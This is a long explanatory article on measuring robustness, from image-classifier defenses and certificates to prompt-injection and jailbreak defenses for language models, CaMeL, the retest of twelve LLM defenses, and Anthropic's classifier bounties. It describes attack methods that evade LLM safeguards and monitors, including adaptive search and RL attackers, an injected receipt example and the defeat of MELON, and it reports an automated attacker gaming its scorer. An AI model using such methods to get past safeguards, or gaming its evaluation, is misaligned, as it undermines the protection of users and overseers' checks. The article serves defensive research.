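Adversarial training and certified defenses have survived the attacks that broke most image-classifier defenses. Carlini named both in a talk where he put the accuracy of the broken defenses at roughly zero. A certified defense comes with a proof that small changes to a given image cannot alter the classifier's answer. Adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from attacks on itself, has no such proof. The evidence for it is a long record of attacks that failed to do much damage.

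### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training looks for weights that make a classifier's average error small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed minimizing the error on the worst allowed version of each image instead:

$$
\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]
$$

Here θ is the weights, L is the loss, δ is the change the attacker adds to image x, and S is the set of allowed changes. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender solves the outer minimization. If training could push the objective close to zero, almost no allowed change would fool the classifier, however the attacker searched for it.

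Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard multi-step gradient attack. On CIFAR-10, the training program runs seven attack steps of 2/255 each on every batch of images, keeping each pixel within 8/255 of its original value. It then updates the weights on the altered images with their correct labels. The resulting network resists PGD, but how well it resists other attacks depends on how close PGD comes to the true maximum.

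Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on a handful of images, from 100,000 random starting points per image. The runs ended far apart but at nearly the same loss, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, but conceded that there might still be isolated points with much higher loss that such attacks rarely reach.

Training against a weak attack is not enough to make a network robust. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that networks trained against a single-step attack with a large perturbation limit adapted to the narrow set of examples this attack produces and had no robustness to projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step attack. Small networks trained against PGD ended up assigning every image to the same class. A wide network trained against PGD correctly classified 87.3% of ordinary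 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training, and 45.8% under 20-step PGD, the hardest attack tested. The researchers called this result "far from satisfactory", published their code and invited others to attack the model.

### The 2018 model under later attacks

The paper appeared at ICLR 2018. Within months, Athalye and colleagues broke other defenses from the same conference. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each defense. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 classifiers without random components.

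Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They start with large steps, halve them when progress stalls, and resume from the best point so far. The first version uses cross-entropy, the usual loss, whose gradient can round to zero when a network is very confident, as happened with the classifiers for voting data. The second uses a loss that divides one difference between output scores by another, so multiplying every score by 1,000 would not change the loss. On one CIFAR-10 defense, the first version left accuracy at 79.67%, while the second reduced it to 41.16%. The third attack searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 random modifications. The defense fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

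AutoAttack lowered accuracy below the designers' reported figure for 48 of the 49 classifiers. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them and 30 points for eight. For the model of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. The original paper reported 45.8%, and its network was slightly more accurate on ordinary images than the tested copy, so the two networks may not be exactly the same. Whichever figure is used, about three years of better attacks lowered the model's accuracy by two to three points.

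The separate results are also reassuring, because they fit the pattern expected when nothing masks the gradients. The three gradient-based attacks left the model's accuracy between 44.28% and 44.75%, while Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, was weaker and left it at 53.10%. On k-winners-take-all, one of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke, the four attacks left accuracy anywhere from 20% to 79%, and Square Attack was the strongest.

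AutoAttack, a standard suite, left that defense with 18.50% accuracy, but the attack that Tramèr and colleagues built for it by hand reduced its accuracy to 0.16%. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for a new defense and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

### Progress on the leaderboard

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defenses based on AutoAttack. To try to avoid the problem of k-winners-take-all, they restrict which defenses they accept. A defense must have generally nonzero gradients, must not use randomness and must not run an optimization while classifying, because defenses that break these rules often only hamper gradient attacks. The ranking therefore covers defenses that a fixed suite of attacks can measure fairly well, which are mostly variants of adversarial training. The maintainers also accept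 results from adaptive attacks, and aim to show the best known robust accuracy for each model.

In the table as of May 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model has 73.71% accuracy under attacks within the 8/255 limit that Mądry and colleagues used, and 93.68% on ordinary images. An undefended network has 0.00% accuracy under attack and 94.78% on ordinary images. The best model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which attributes the gains to more computation, better synthetic training images and a better balance between network size and data. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists it first, so the top-ranked model has not changed in two years.

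RobustBench's maintainers keep checking claims because reported records can be too high. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) added a processing step to the leading models and reported a new record of 75.28%. RobustBench lists the result at 73.10%, slightly below the model without the extra step.

Some of the remaining errors may come from the images rather than the classifier. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* tested people on the altered images that the leading model got wrong, and the people also got many of them wrong. On images of 32 by 32 pixels, a change of 8/255 sometimes makes the picture unrecognizable. No classifier should be expected to reach 100% on this benchmark, and one that did would probably be relying on something other than what people see.

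Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust models with ordinary models of the same design, or of a similar design when nobody had published a figure for the same one. The average drop in accuracy was 7.59 points on CIFAR-10, 8.52 on ImageNet and 17.47 on CIFAR-100. With exact matches only, the drop was 7.92 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.96 on CIFAR-100.

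The evidence for adversarial training is good for evidence of this kind. Its designers stated a threat model and an accuracy under attack, explained why stronger attacks should not lower that accuracy much, and published what others needed to prove them wrong. Others then tried to do so with different attack methods. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) derives a later attack from a different formulation of the problem, and it gives almost the same accuracies as AutoAttack on the top RobustBench models. In Karl Popper's terms, the claim is corroborated because it has passed tests that it could have failed. It remains unproved because 44.04% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a new attack could lower it.

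The surviving claim is also modest. In his talk, Carlini compares standards across fields, using figures he credits to David Evans. Cryptographers design for an attack success rate of 2⁻¹²⁸ and consider a system broken at 2⁻¹²⁷. In machine learning, attacks succeeded half the time against a good defense. Even the best CIFAR-10 model of 2026 fails on more than a quarter of the images.

### Randomized smoothing

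A proof can replace the search for better attacks, but exact methods work only on fairly small networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) turns any classifier f into a new one, g, without analyzing the network. To label an image, g runs f on many copies of it, each with random Gaussian noise of strength σ added, and returns the label that f gives most often.

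The method works because a small change to the image barely moves the cloud of noisy copies around it. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so f must give a similar mix of labels on both.

To make this exact, suppose there are only two labels, A and B, and f gives label A to a share p_A of the noisy copies of x, where p_A is more than half. An attacker now shifts the image by δ. We want to know how small the share of A could become, given that we know nothing else about f. The worst possible f gives label B to the points that become relatively more likely when the cloud shifts, which are the points farthest along the direction of δ. Its boundary is therefore a flat plane at right angles to δ. For the share of A at x to equal p_A, the plane must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Moving the image toward the plane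 by a distance ‖δ‖ reduces the share of A to

$$
\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)
$$

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), so g still answers A. With more than two labels, let p_B be the share of the runner-up. The answer of g then cannot change within the radius

$$
R \;=\; \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)
$$

With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, and the radius is about 0.32 in the L2 norm. An attacker who changed 100 pixel values by about 8 steps each, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, would make a change of about that size. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the formula can't be improved without further knowledge of f, because for any larger change some classifier with the same shares would give a different answer.

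### Why the certificate comes with a confidence level

The theorem uses p_A and p_B, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by running f on 100,000 noisy copies of the image. They use a lower confidence bound for p_A instead of the observed share, and one minus that bound for p_B. If 90,000 of the copies get label A, the bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.897, and the radius shrinks from 0.320 to 0.316. With 900 out of 1,000 copies, the radius would be about 0.28.

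Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong because of unlucky sampling, so about ten of 10,000 certificates could be wrong. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if f labels all 100,000 copies correctly, the bound on p_A stays just below 1, which caps the radius at about 0.95 when σ = 0.25.

The same kind of calculation was of little use for 300 failed jailbreak attempts, because real attackers do not draw their prompts from the testers' source. Here the testers choose the noise themselves, so they know its distribution exactly. The theorem uses an average over this noise to establish a result that holds for every δ an attacker could choose within the radius.

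### What a certificate leaves out

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier g classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet tests, certified accuracy falls quickly as the radius grows, and the extra noise needed for larger radii also lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

| Noise level σ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified L2 radius | Certified accuracy |
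|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

These radii are small compared with the changes allowed in the usual CIFAR-10 tests. An attacker who changes all 3,072 color values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it an L2 distance of about 1.74. If every value changes by the same amount, a certificate with a radius of 0.32 covers changes of only up to about 1.5/255.

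Certification is also slow, taking 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card. An ordinary prediction with 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier returned no label 12% of the time because none was far enough ahead. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can make this happen much more often. The certificate guarantees the answer of an ideal classifier g that uses unlimited noisy copies, which no deployed system computes.

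A certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is right, so on a new image with no known label, g may be stably wrong. A certificate also doesn't cover changes outside the chosen norm, and empirical robustness has the same limitation. Croce and colleagues give the example of heavy fog added to CIFAR-10 images, on which a standard model had 74.4% accuracy and three adversarially trained models had between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on average across many such corruptions.

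When a model's accuracy under attack is close to its proven lower bound, little doubt remains about its robustness. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST model that its designers had trained to be easy to certify. For changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, and the designers had already proved a lower bound of 93.32%. Unless the proof contains an error, future attacks within that limit can lower accuracy on that test set by at most another 0.64 points. No comparable pair of bounds exists for the leading CIFAR-10 models.

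### A proved kernel and a hardware flaw

Computer security has a longer history of proofs, and one of its best results shows how a correct proof can fail to protect a real system. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can reach which data. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) reports that researchers verified seL4's 8,700 lines of code with 200,000 lines of proof. In 2013 they proved that information can flow between programs only as the security policy allows.

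Spectre, a flaw in the processors that run such software, became public four years later. To save time, a processor guesses which branch of a program will come next and starts executing it early. When the branch depends on a secret, this produces small differences in timing, which an attacker can measure to infer the secret. Spectre thus violated the confidentiality that seL4's proof was supposed to guarantee. The proof contained no mistake, but it described a machine in which, unlike in real processors, timing carries no information.

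Adding the missing property to the proof is hard. Böhme says that a rule against speculating on secret-dependent branches would address Spectre, but the related flaw Meltdown needs a different rule, about the processor's cache. Other processor optimizations, including future ones, may need further rules. He concludes that we must assume that any sufficiently large system has exploitable flaws, and proposes using each new attack to repair both the system and the method that failed to catch the flaw.

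The proof is still valuable because an attacker trying to break the proved property can no longer count on an ordinary programming error in the kernel and has to exploit something outside the proof's model, such as the hardware. An image certificate offers a similar benefit on a smaller scale, since it rules out one precisely described set of attacks and leaves the rest to other defenses.

### Why jailbreaks resist proof

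Language models have no comparable guarantees against jailbreaks. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that jailbreaking lacks the formal definition of success and the bounded set of attacks that made image robustness provable. The coauthors include Carlini and Tramèr, who broke many image defenses.

Because there is no formal definition of a harmful reply, researchers usually ask another language model to judge whether a reply is harmful, and that model can make mistakes or be fooled by an attack. A defense that filters replies with a similar model may get a nearly perfect score only because the filter and the judge miss the same harmful replies. People who are not experts also struggle to tell whether bomb-making instructions would work.

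Bounding the attacks is just as hard, because the rule against harmful replies is supposed to hold for every prompt, so there is no original prompt from which to measure a distance. Attackers can invent a role-play, spread a request over several turns or break it into innocent-looking questions. Some successful attacks are trivial, though, such as asking the model to repeat harmful text the attacker supplied.

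Rando and colleagues consider the objection that researchers could define smaller problems, such as jailbreaks that may add only a prefix of fixed length. They favor such problems for scientific work because progress on them would at least be measurable. But a proof about short prefixes would not protect against an attacker who writes a longer one. The norm bound used for image classifiers already described real attackers poorly, and a prefix bound would describe them even less accurately.

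### Security by design: CaMeL

Robustness to prompt injection is a more promising property to prove, at least when the attacker wants an AI agent to take an action. Rando and colleagues note that the attacker's goal is then often clear, such as making the agent send an unauthorized email, and that testers can measure success directly. A program can check who receives an email without judging whether any text is harmful.

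Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) build on this in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* with a system called CaMeL. They assume that attackers will sometimes fool the language model, so they restrict what a fooled model can do.

Suppose a user asks an agent to forward this month's travel receipts to the company's accountant, and one receipt contains hidden instructions to send the user's files to a stranger. In an ordinary agent, a single model reads both the request and the receipts and chooses the next action, so the hidden text can change that choice. CaMeL uses two models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a short program that finds the receipts, looks up the accountant's address, and sends the email. The second extracts values such as dates and amounts from the untrusted text, but it cannot use tools.

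An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels every value with its origin and who may see it, and new values inherit the labels of the values they were computed from. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. For example, a policy might allow an email containing private files only if the recipient already has access to them. If the check fails, the interpreter blocks the action or asks the user.

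CaMeL thus guarantees that untrusted text cannot add steps to the program and that data cannot reach a tool in a way the policy forbids. Both guarantees hold however persuasive the injected text is, because the interpreter enforces them and does not take instructions from that text. They depend on an honest user request, correct labels and policies, and an interpreter without bugs. Better attacks on the language model do not weaken them, but such attacks could defeat a model that has only learned to ignore injected instructions.

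Even with CaMeL's guarantees, injected text can make the second model extract a wrong amount or write a misleading summary, and the program will use the result wherever the policy allows. Somebody also has to write policies strict enough to block harmful actions without interrupting the user so often that they may start approving everything. Some tasks do not fit the design because the agent must read the untrusted data before it can plan the steps. CaMeL also does not defend against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker.

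Information can also leak through side channels. If a program fetches a web page once for each item in a private list, the page's owner can count the visits and learn the length of the list, even though the program never sent a private value. As with Spectre and seL4, the attacker learns the secret from a side effect of the computation that the data-flow rules do not fully cover.

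## Twelve language-model defenses retested with adaptive attacks

Designers of language-model defenses have no proof that their defenses stop jailbreaks, so they cite failed attacks as evidence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked twelve published defenses. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. The paper later appeared at USENIX Security 2026, a leading computer security conference.

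### How the defenses work

Nasr and colleagues wanted a variety of techniques, and they sorted the twelve defenses into four groups.

Prompting defenses change only the text around a request. Spotlighting marks which parts of the prompt the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted data to keep the model focused on it. RPO adds text optimized to make the model refuse harmful requests.

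Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign retrain the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters, separate models that read the main model's input or output and block whatever looks like an attack.

Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the untrusted text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text, and the system rejects the text. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a request for a summary in place of the user's task. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the instruction for that call probably came from the data rather than the user.

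RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks, so Nasr and colleagues tested them on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. They tested the other ten defenses against prompt injection, using AgentDojo for eight of them. AgentDojo simulates a workplace where an agent uses tools such as email and a calendar, and an attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

### One loop and four kinds of attack

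In each round of every attack in the study, the attacker proposes candidate texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results, selects the most promising texts, and updates the method or the candidates for the next round.

A gradient attack uses the model's weights to estimate which words to swap. It is less reliable for text than for images because a small change in wording can have a large, unpredictable effect. Nasr and colleagues used it only on RPO.

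In the reinforcement learning attack, the attacker was a language model without safety training. Nasr and colleagues gave it the methods section of the paper that described the defense. The model made five attempts per session and received the system's reply and a score after each one. Training then adjusted its weights to favor the attempts that had scored well.

The search attack keeps a pool of candidate attacks instead of training the attacker. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites some of them based on how the target responded, and another model grades the new versions from 1 to 10. These grades guide the search before its first success, when a plain record of success or failure would show only failures. The search could make up to 800 attempts on each test case.

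People also wrote attacks by hand, in a public competition.

An automated attacker may learn to exploit the scoring instead of the defense. In the StruQ test, the goal was to make the model print a certain phrase. The attacker raised its score by repeating a string many times, which worked because language models tend to echo repeated text. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all the attacks by hand for this kind of exploit.

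### Success rates before and after

The table compares the results of AgentDojo's fixed attack and the adaptive search on the same 80 test cases. The underlying model is Gemini 2.5 Pro in every row except the last, where the defense, Meta-SecAlign, is itself a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B.

| Defense | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 30% | 100% |
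| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 5% (designers reported 2%) | 96% |

Nasr and colleagues attacked the remaining four defenses with reinforcement learning. Their attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, compared with 96% for the gradient attack, and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. They also evaded Data Sentinel every time, although its designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. With Data Sentinel in place, the main model still did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

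The study reports that fixed attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had success rates as low as 1%, and that the search raised them above 95%. In the detailed results, the 1% rate is for Spotlighting on top of Meta-SecAlign. On Gemini, Spotlighting barely reduced the success rate of even the fixed attack, so a designer who compared it with an undefended Gemini would have seen little benefit before trying an adaptive attack.

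Attacks on MELON succeeded more often when the attacker had a description of the defense. With Llama 3.3 70B as the underlying model, a search that used no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time. Given a full description, the attacking model learned to write instructions that applied during the user's real task but not during the summary, and success rose to 95%.

Other researchers have broken some of the same defenses with different methods. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites an earlier test of Circuit Breakers that reached a 100% attack success rate on both published models by making three changes to the attack the defense's designers had used. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) reports a white-box attack on Data Sentinel that succeeded on every held-out task without knowing the secret key. According to *Claudini* (2026), attacks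 written by AI agents also reach a 100% success rate against Meta-SecAlign.

### The competition

More than 500 people took part in the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but nobody told them whether a defense was in place. The environment scored their attempts automatically, and human judges ruled on appeals when the scoring was wrong. Between them, the participants solved all 40 challenges.

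The competition and the automated search shared 29 scenarios. People broke all 29, while the search broke 69% with 800 attempts per scenario. This comparison favors the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

### Why old attack prompts overstate robustness

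Many designers test a defense on a published set of attack prompts that worked on an earlier model but may fail on the current one even without a defense. Nasr and colleagues found that AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense, while the search broke the undefended model in 75% of cases. A designer who tested a useless defense on GPT-5 Mini with the fixed attack would therefore have seen no successful attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes the same problem with Claude Haiku 4.5, on which the fixed attack succeeded 0.3% of the time with no defense.

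Designers can also fit a defense to the known attacks, on purpose or by accident. In an earlier study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) measured what an attacker gains by adapting. They tested eight defenses on agents built from two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B. They had white-box access and optimized strings of text to add to the malicious instructions. Every adaptive attack succeeded more than half the time. On the Llama agent, ordinary injections had worked only 9% of the time with no defense.

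One of the eight defenses was a filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability. It caught 65% of the strings from a standard optimizer, which look like gibberish. When Zhan and colleagues switched to a method that also keeps the text natural, the filter caught 1%. On the Llama agent, the attack success rate against this filter rose from 22% with the standard strings to 61% with the adapted ones. The success rate against another defense, which paraphrased incoming text to break up such strings, rose from 8% to 54%. The standard strings also came from an optimizer, so much of the gain seems to come from targeting the specific defense. Zhan and colleagues tested each defense alone and did not test combinations, which might have been harder to break.

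Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, looked at what an attacker can learn from failed attempts. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios, such as protecting a password or reviewing a paper, and uses Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both as attackers and as defenders. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and remembers them all, while the defender starts each round afresh. In the first round, attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time, depending on the defender. Over 15 rounds, they succeeded in 7.9% of contests against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and the rates were still rising. (In the conference abstract, Jain and colleagues gave an earlier range of 8.3% to 19.0%.)

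Repetition alone could explain much of that increase, since an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt would work at least once in 15 independent attempts about 14% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a control on three scenarios. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers who had the same 15 attempts but no memory of them won none. The exact size of the gap between the first round and the fifteenth is less informative, because Jain and colleagues had revised their scenarios to let successes emerge over several rounds.

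They also replayed the inputs from 62 successful contests. The replays worked 67% of the time against the same model but only 12% of the time against the other two. Using published attack prompts on a new model is much like replaying inputs against a different model, so we should expect a low success rate even if the new model is just as vulnerable.

The gap between fixed and adaptive tests is sometimes narrower than Nasr and colleagues found. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack on each defense with the most successful adaptive one, using the small model Qwen3-4B. The average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones.

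### What the retest refutes

One verified successful attack refutes a claim that a defense withstands attackers who adapt to it. Nasr and colleagues did not tightly limit the attacker's computing budget, and say they wanted to know whether each defense works, not how hard it is to break. This is the usual standard in security, and a fair one for a system that anybody can query. A defense that fails this standard may still meet a narrower claim, such as stopping the attacks already in circulation. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a new defense for AI agents, makes only this kind of claim. Its designers also tried an adaptive attack, which failed because it never received a useful signal. They did not count this in the defense's favor, writing that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness."

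Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing success rates across the twelve defenses. For each defense, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work and followed the designers' own benchmarks where they could. The 100% against Circuit Breakers and the 71% against PIGuard therefore come from different attacks with different goals.

The defenses may still make attacks harder. The next table gives the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed and the median number of attempts before the first successful attack, excluding cases where the search never succeeded.

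| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Median attempts (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Search success (GPT-5 Mini) | Median attempts (GPT-5 Mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 74% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 14 | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 14 | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 30 | 81% | 81 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 21 | 75% | 45 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 46 | 49% | 82 |
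| Model Armor | 59% | 22 | 56% | 76 |
| MELON | 58% | 20 | 71% | 110 |

On Gemini, the prompting defenses raised the number of attempts the search needed by one. PIGuard more than tripled that number, but it also blocked so much legitimate work that the agent completed about half as many tasks. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defenses don't make a model more robust. That fits the Gemini results but not those for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, which is plausible but untested. Small differences in the table mean little, because the search ran only once per case and its results vary a lot between runs.

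The competition results also suggest that some defenses slow people down. In the one scenario used to test MELON, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on, and 0.4% succeeded with MELON. A patient attacker only needs to make more attempts, but the lower success rate could matter if failed attempts raise an alarm. On most models, submissions succeeded more often with the PromptGuard filter than without it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, the success rate was 23.8% with the filter and 9.3% without it. A filter is unlikely to help attackers, so these rates probably also reflect who attempted each challenge and how often they resubmitted an attack that worked.

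### The designers' replies

Chawin Sitawarin, who ran the search attacks for Nasr and colleagues, had helped design StruQ, one of the defenses they broke. He is also an author of *SecPO*, a new defense from the Berkeley group behind StruQ and Meta-SecAlign. In that paper, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) accept that adaptive attacks succeed against Meta-SecAlign more than 95% of the time, and they give two reasons.

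Meta-SecAlign was trained only on simple, fixed attacks. Its training objective is also flawed. The objective rewards the model for answering the user instead of following the injected instruction, but it also penalizes the model for departing from the original model's behavior on the same input. Because the original model follows injected instructions, the penalty pushes the new model back toward following them. SecPO instead compares the new model with how the original would behave if the injection were absent. It also uses adversarial training, with up to 240 attempts to find a strong attack for each training example.

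Chen and colleagues then ran the same 800-attempt search on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B. The search succeeded in 81.3% of cases with no defense, 78.8% with Meta-SecAlign's training and 8.8% with SecPO, with no noticeable loss on ordinary tasks. The average cost of a successful attack rose from $5.92 to $34.90, although the higher figure is based on only seven successes. The 2025 retest did not attempt this sort of measurement, which is useful to a defender even if the defense is not secure against everyone.

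The 8.8% is still a lower bound on how vulnerable the model is. The same group's experience with another defense shows how much too low such a figure can be. In August, *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) reported that its defense reduced the success rate of an adaptive attack called PISmith to 9.0%, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. PISmith uses reinforcement learning to train a new attacker for each target. It seemed a demanding test because *PISmith* (2026) reports that it did much better than search attacks against a smaller Meta-SecAlign model. In October, Chen and colleagues' search attack on SecOPD succeeded 86.7% of the time. PISmith had ten attempts per case in these tests and the search had 800, which may explain part of the difference.

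Chen and colleagues tested SecPO with both kinds of attack, and no attack succeeded more than 13.3% of the time. They do not consider prompt injection solved and say stronger attacks may defeat their model. The attacks that still work tend to present the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's work.

### Defenses outside the model

Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar systems because attacks on them were certain to fail in most of the study's scenarios. They add that a fair test would need scenarios in which the agent's plan depends on the untrusted data.

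A simpler safeguard outside the model has also done well. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran an adaptive attacker for hundreds of rounds against nine setups meant to keep secrets from leaking. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each reply before delivery, leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. That is good evidence that the filter stops this attacker, but a different one might find a way to get a disguised secret past it.

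*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that designers of out-of-band defenses still report most of their results on fixed attacks. Some designers, including CaMeL's, have attacked their own systems, but nobody has yet run an independent retest of these defenses as broad as the one by Nasr and colleagues.

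## A deployed safeguard tested by paid attackers: Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states its main claim about jailbreaks in terms of how difficult they are for attackers. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the aim as making models "harder to use for catastrophic harm". The company's June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that it wanted broad jailbreaks to be "very expensive to produce", and that somebody would probably find one eventually.

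This is more modest than the near-zero success rates that designers reported for the twelve retested defenses, but the same asymmetry applies. A successful attack puts an upper limit on the effort needed to break a system, because someone else could repeat it with the same effort or less. Only a proof could put a firm lower limit on that effort, and nobody has one for a language model. The best available substitute is the time capable people have spent trying and failing to break the system, which is why Anthropic pays people to attack it.

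### The filters and the test for breaking them

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters, both retrained language models. The input classifier reads the user's prompt, and the output classifier reads the main model's reply as it is written and can stop it at any point. Anthropic builds their training data from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which might allow explaining household chemicals but forbid explaining how to purify restricted ones. A language model writes example prompts and replies for each category, and Anthropic then has them translated, reworded and put into the form of known jailbreaks.

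Attackers in the tests look for a universal jailbreak, one prompting strategy that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues worry most about people without expertise, who would need help with many steps and couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one. A grading model compares each answer with answers from a model without safeguards. An answer with at least half as much relevant detail counts as a success.

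### The first bounty and the public demo

Anthropic ran the first large test as a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. It invited 405 people, of whom 183 made a serious attempt over two months to get a prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000 per report, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), which explains the paper's lower headline figure of "over 3,000". None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six.

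The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for it to be deployed. One report did seem to answer everything, but only because a bug let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. Sharma and colleagues did not count it against the classifiers. That is fair for judging the classifiers themselves, but the bug would have been just as useful to a real attacker.

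Scores could also be too high. Many of the best reports earned points by making the question vaguer or drawing out very long answers, and Sharma and colleagues think these answers were much less useful than their scores indicate.

A later version increased the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, it reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Because those prompts were a fixed set, the result is little evidence of how well it stops people who adapt their attacks.

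In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons, to test it against people who could adapt their attacks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants got past at least one question and spent about 3,700 hours on the task. On the third day, the company announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh, one with a universal jailbreak and another with one that Anthropic considered borderline. The four received $55,000 in total.

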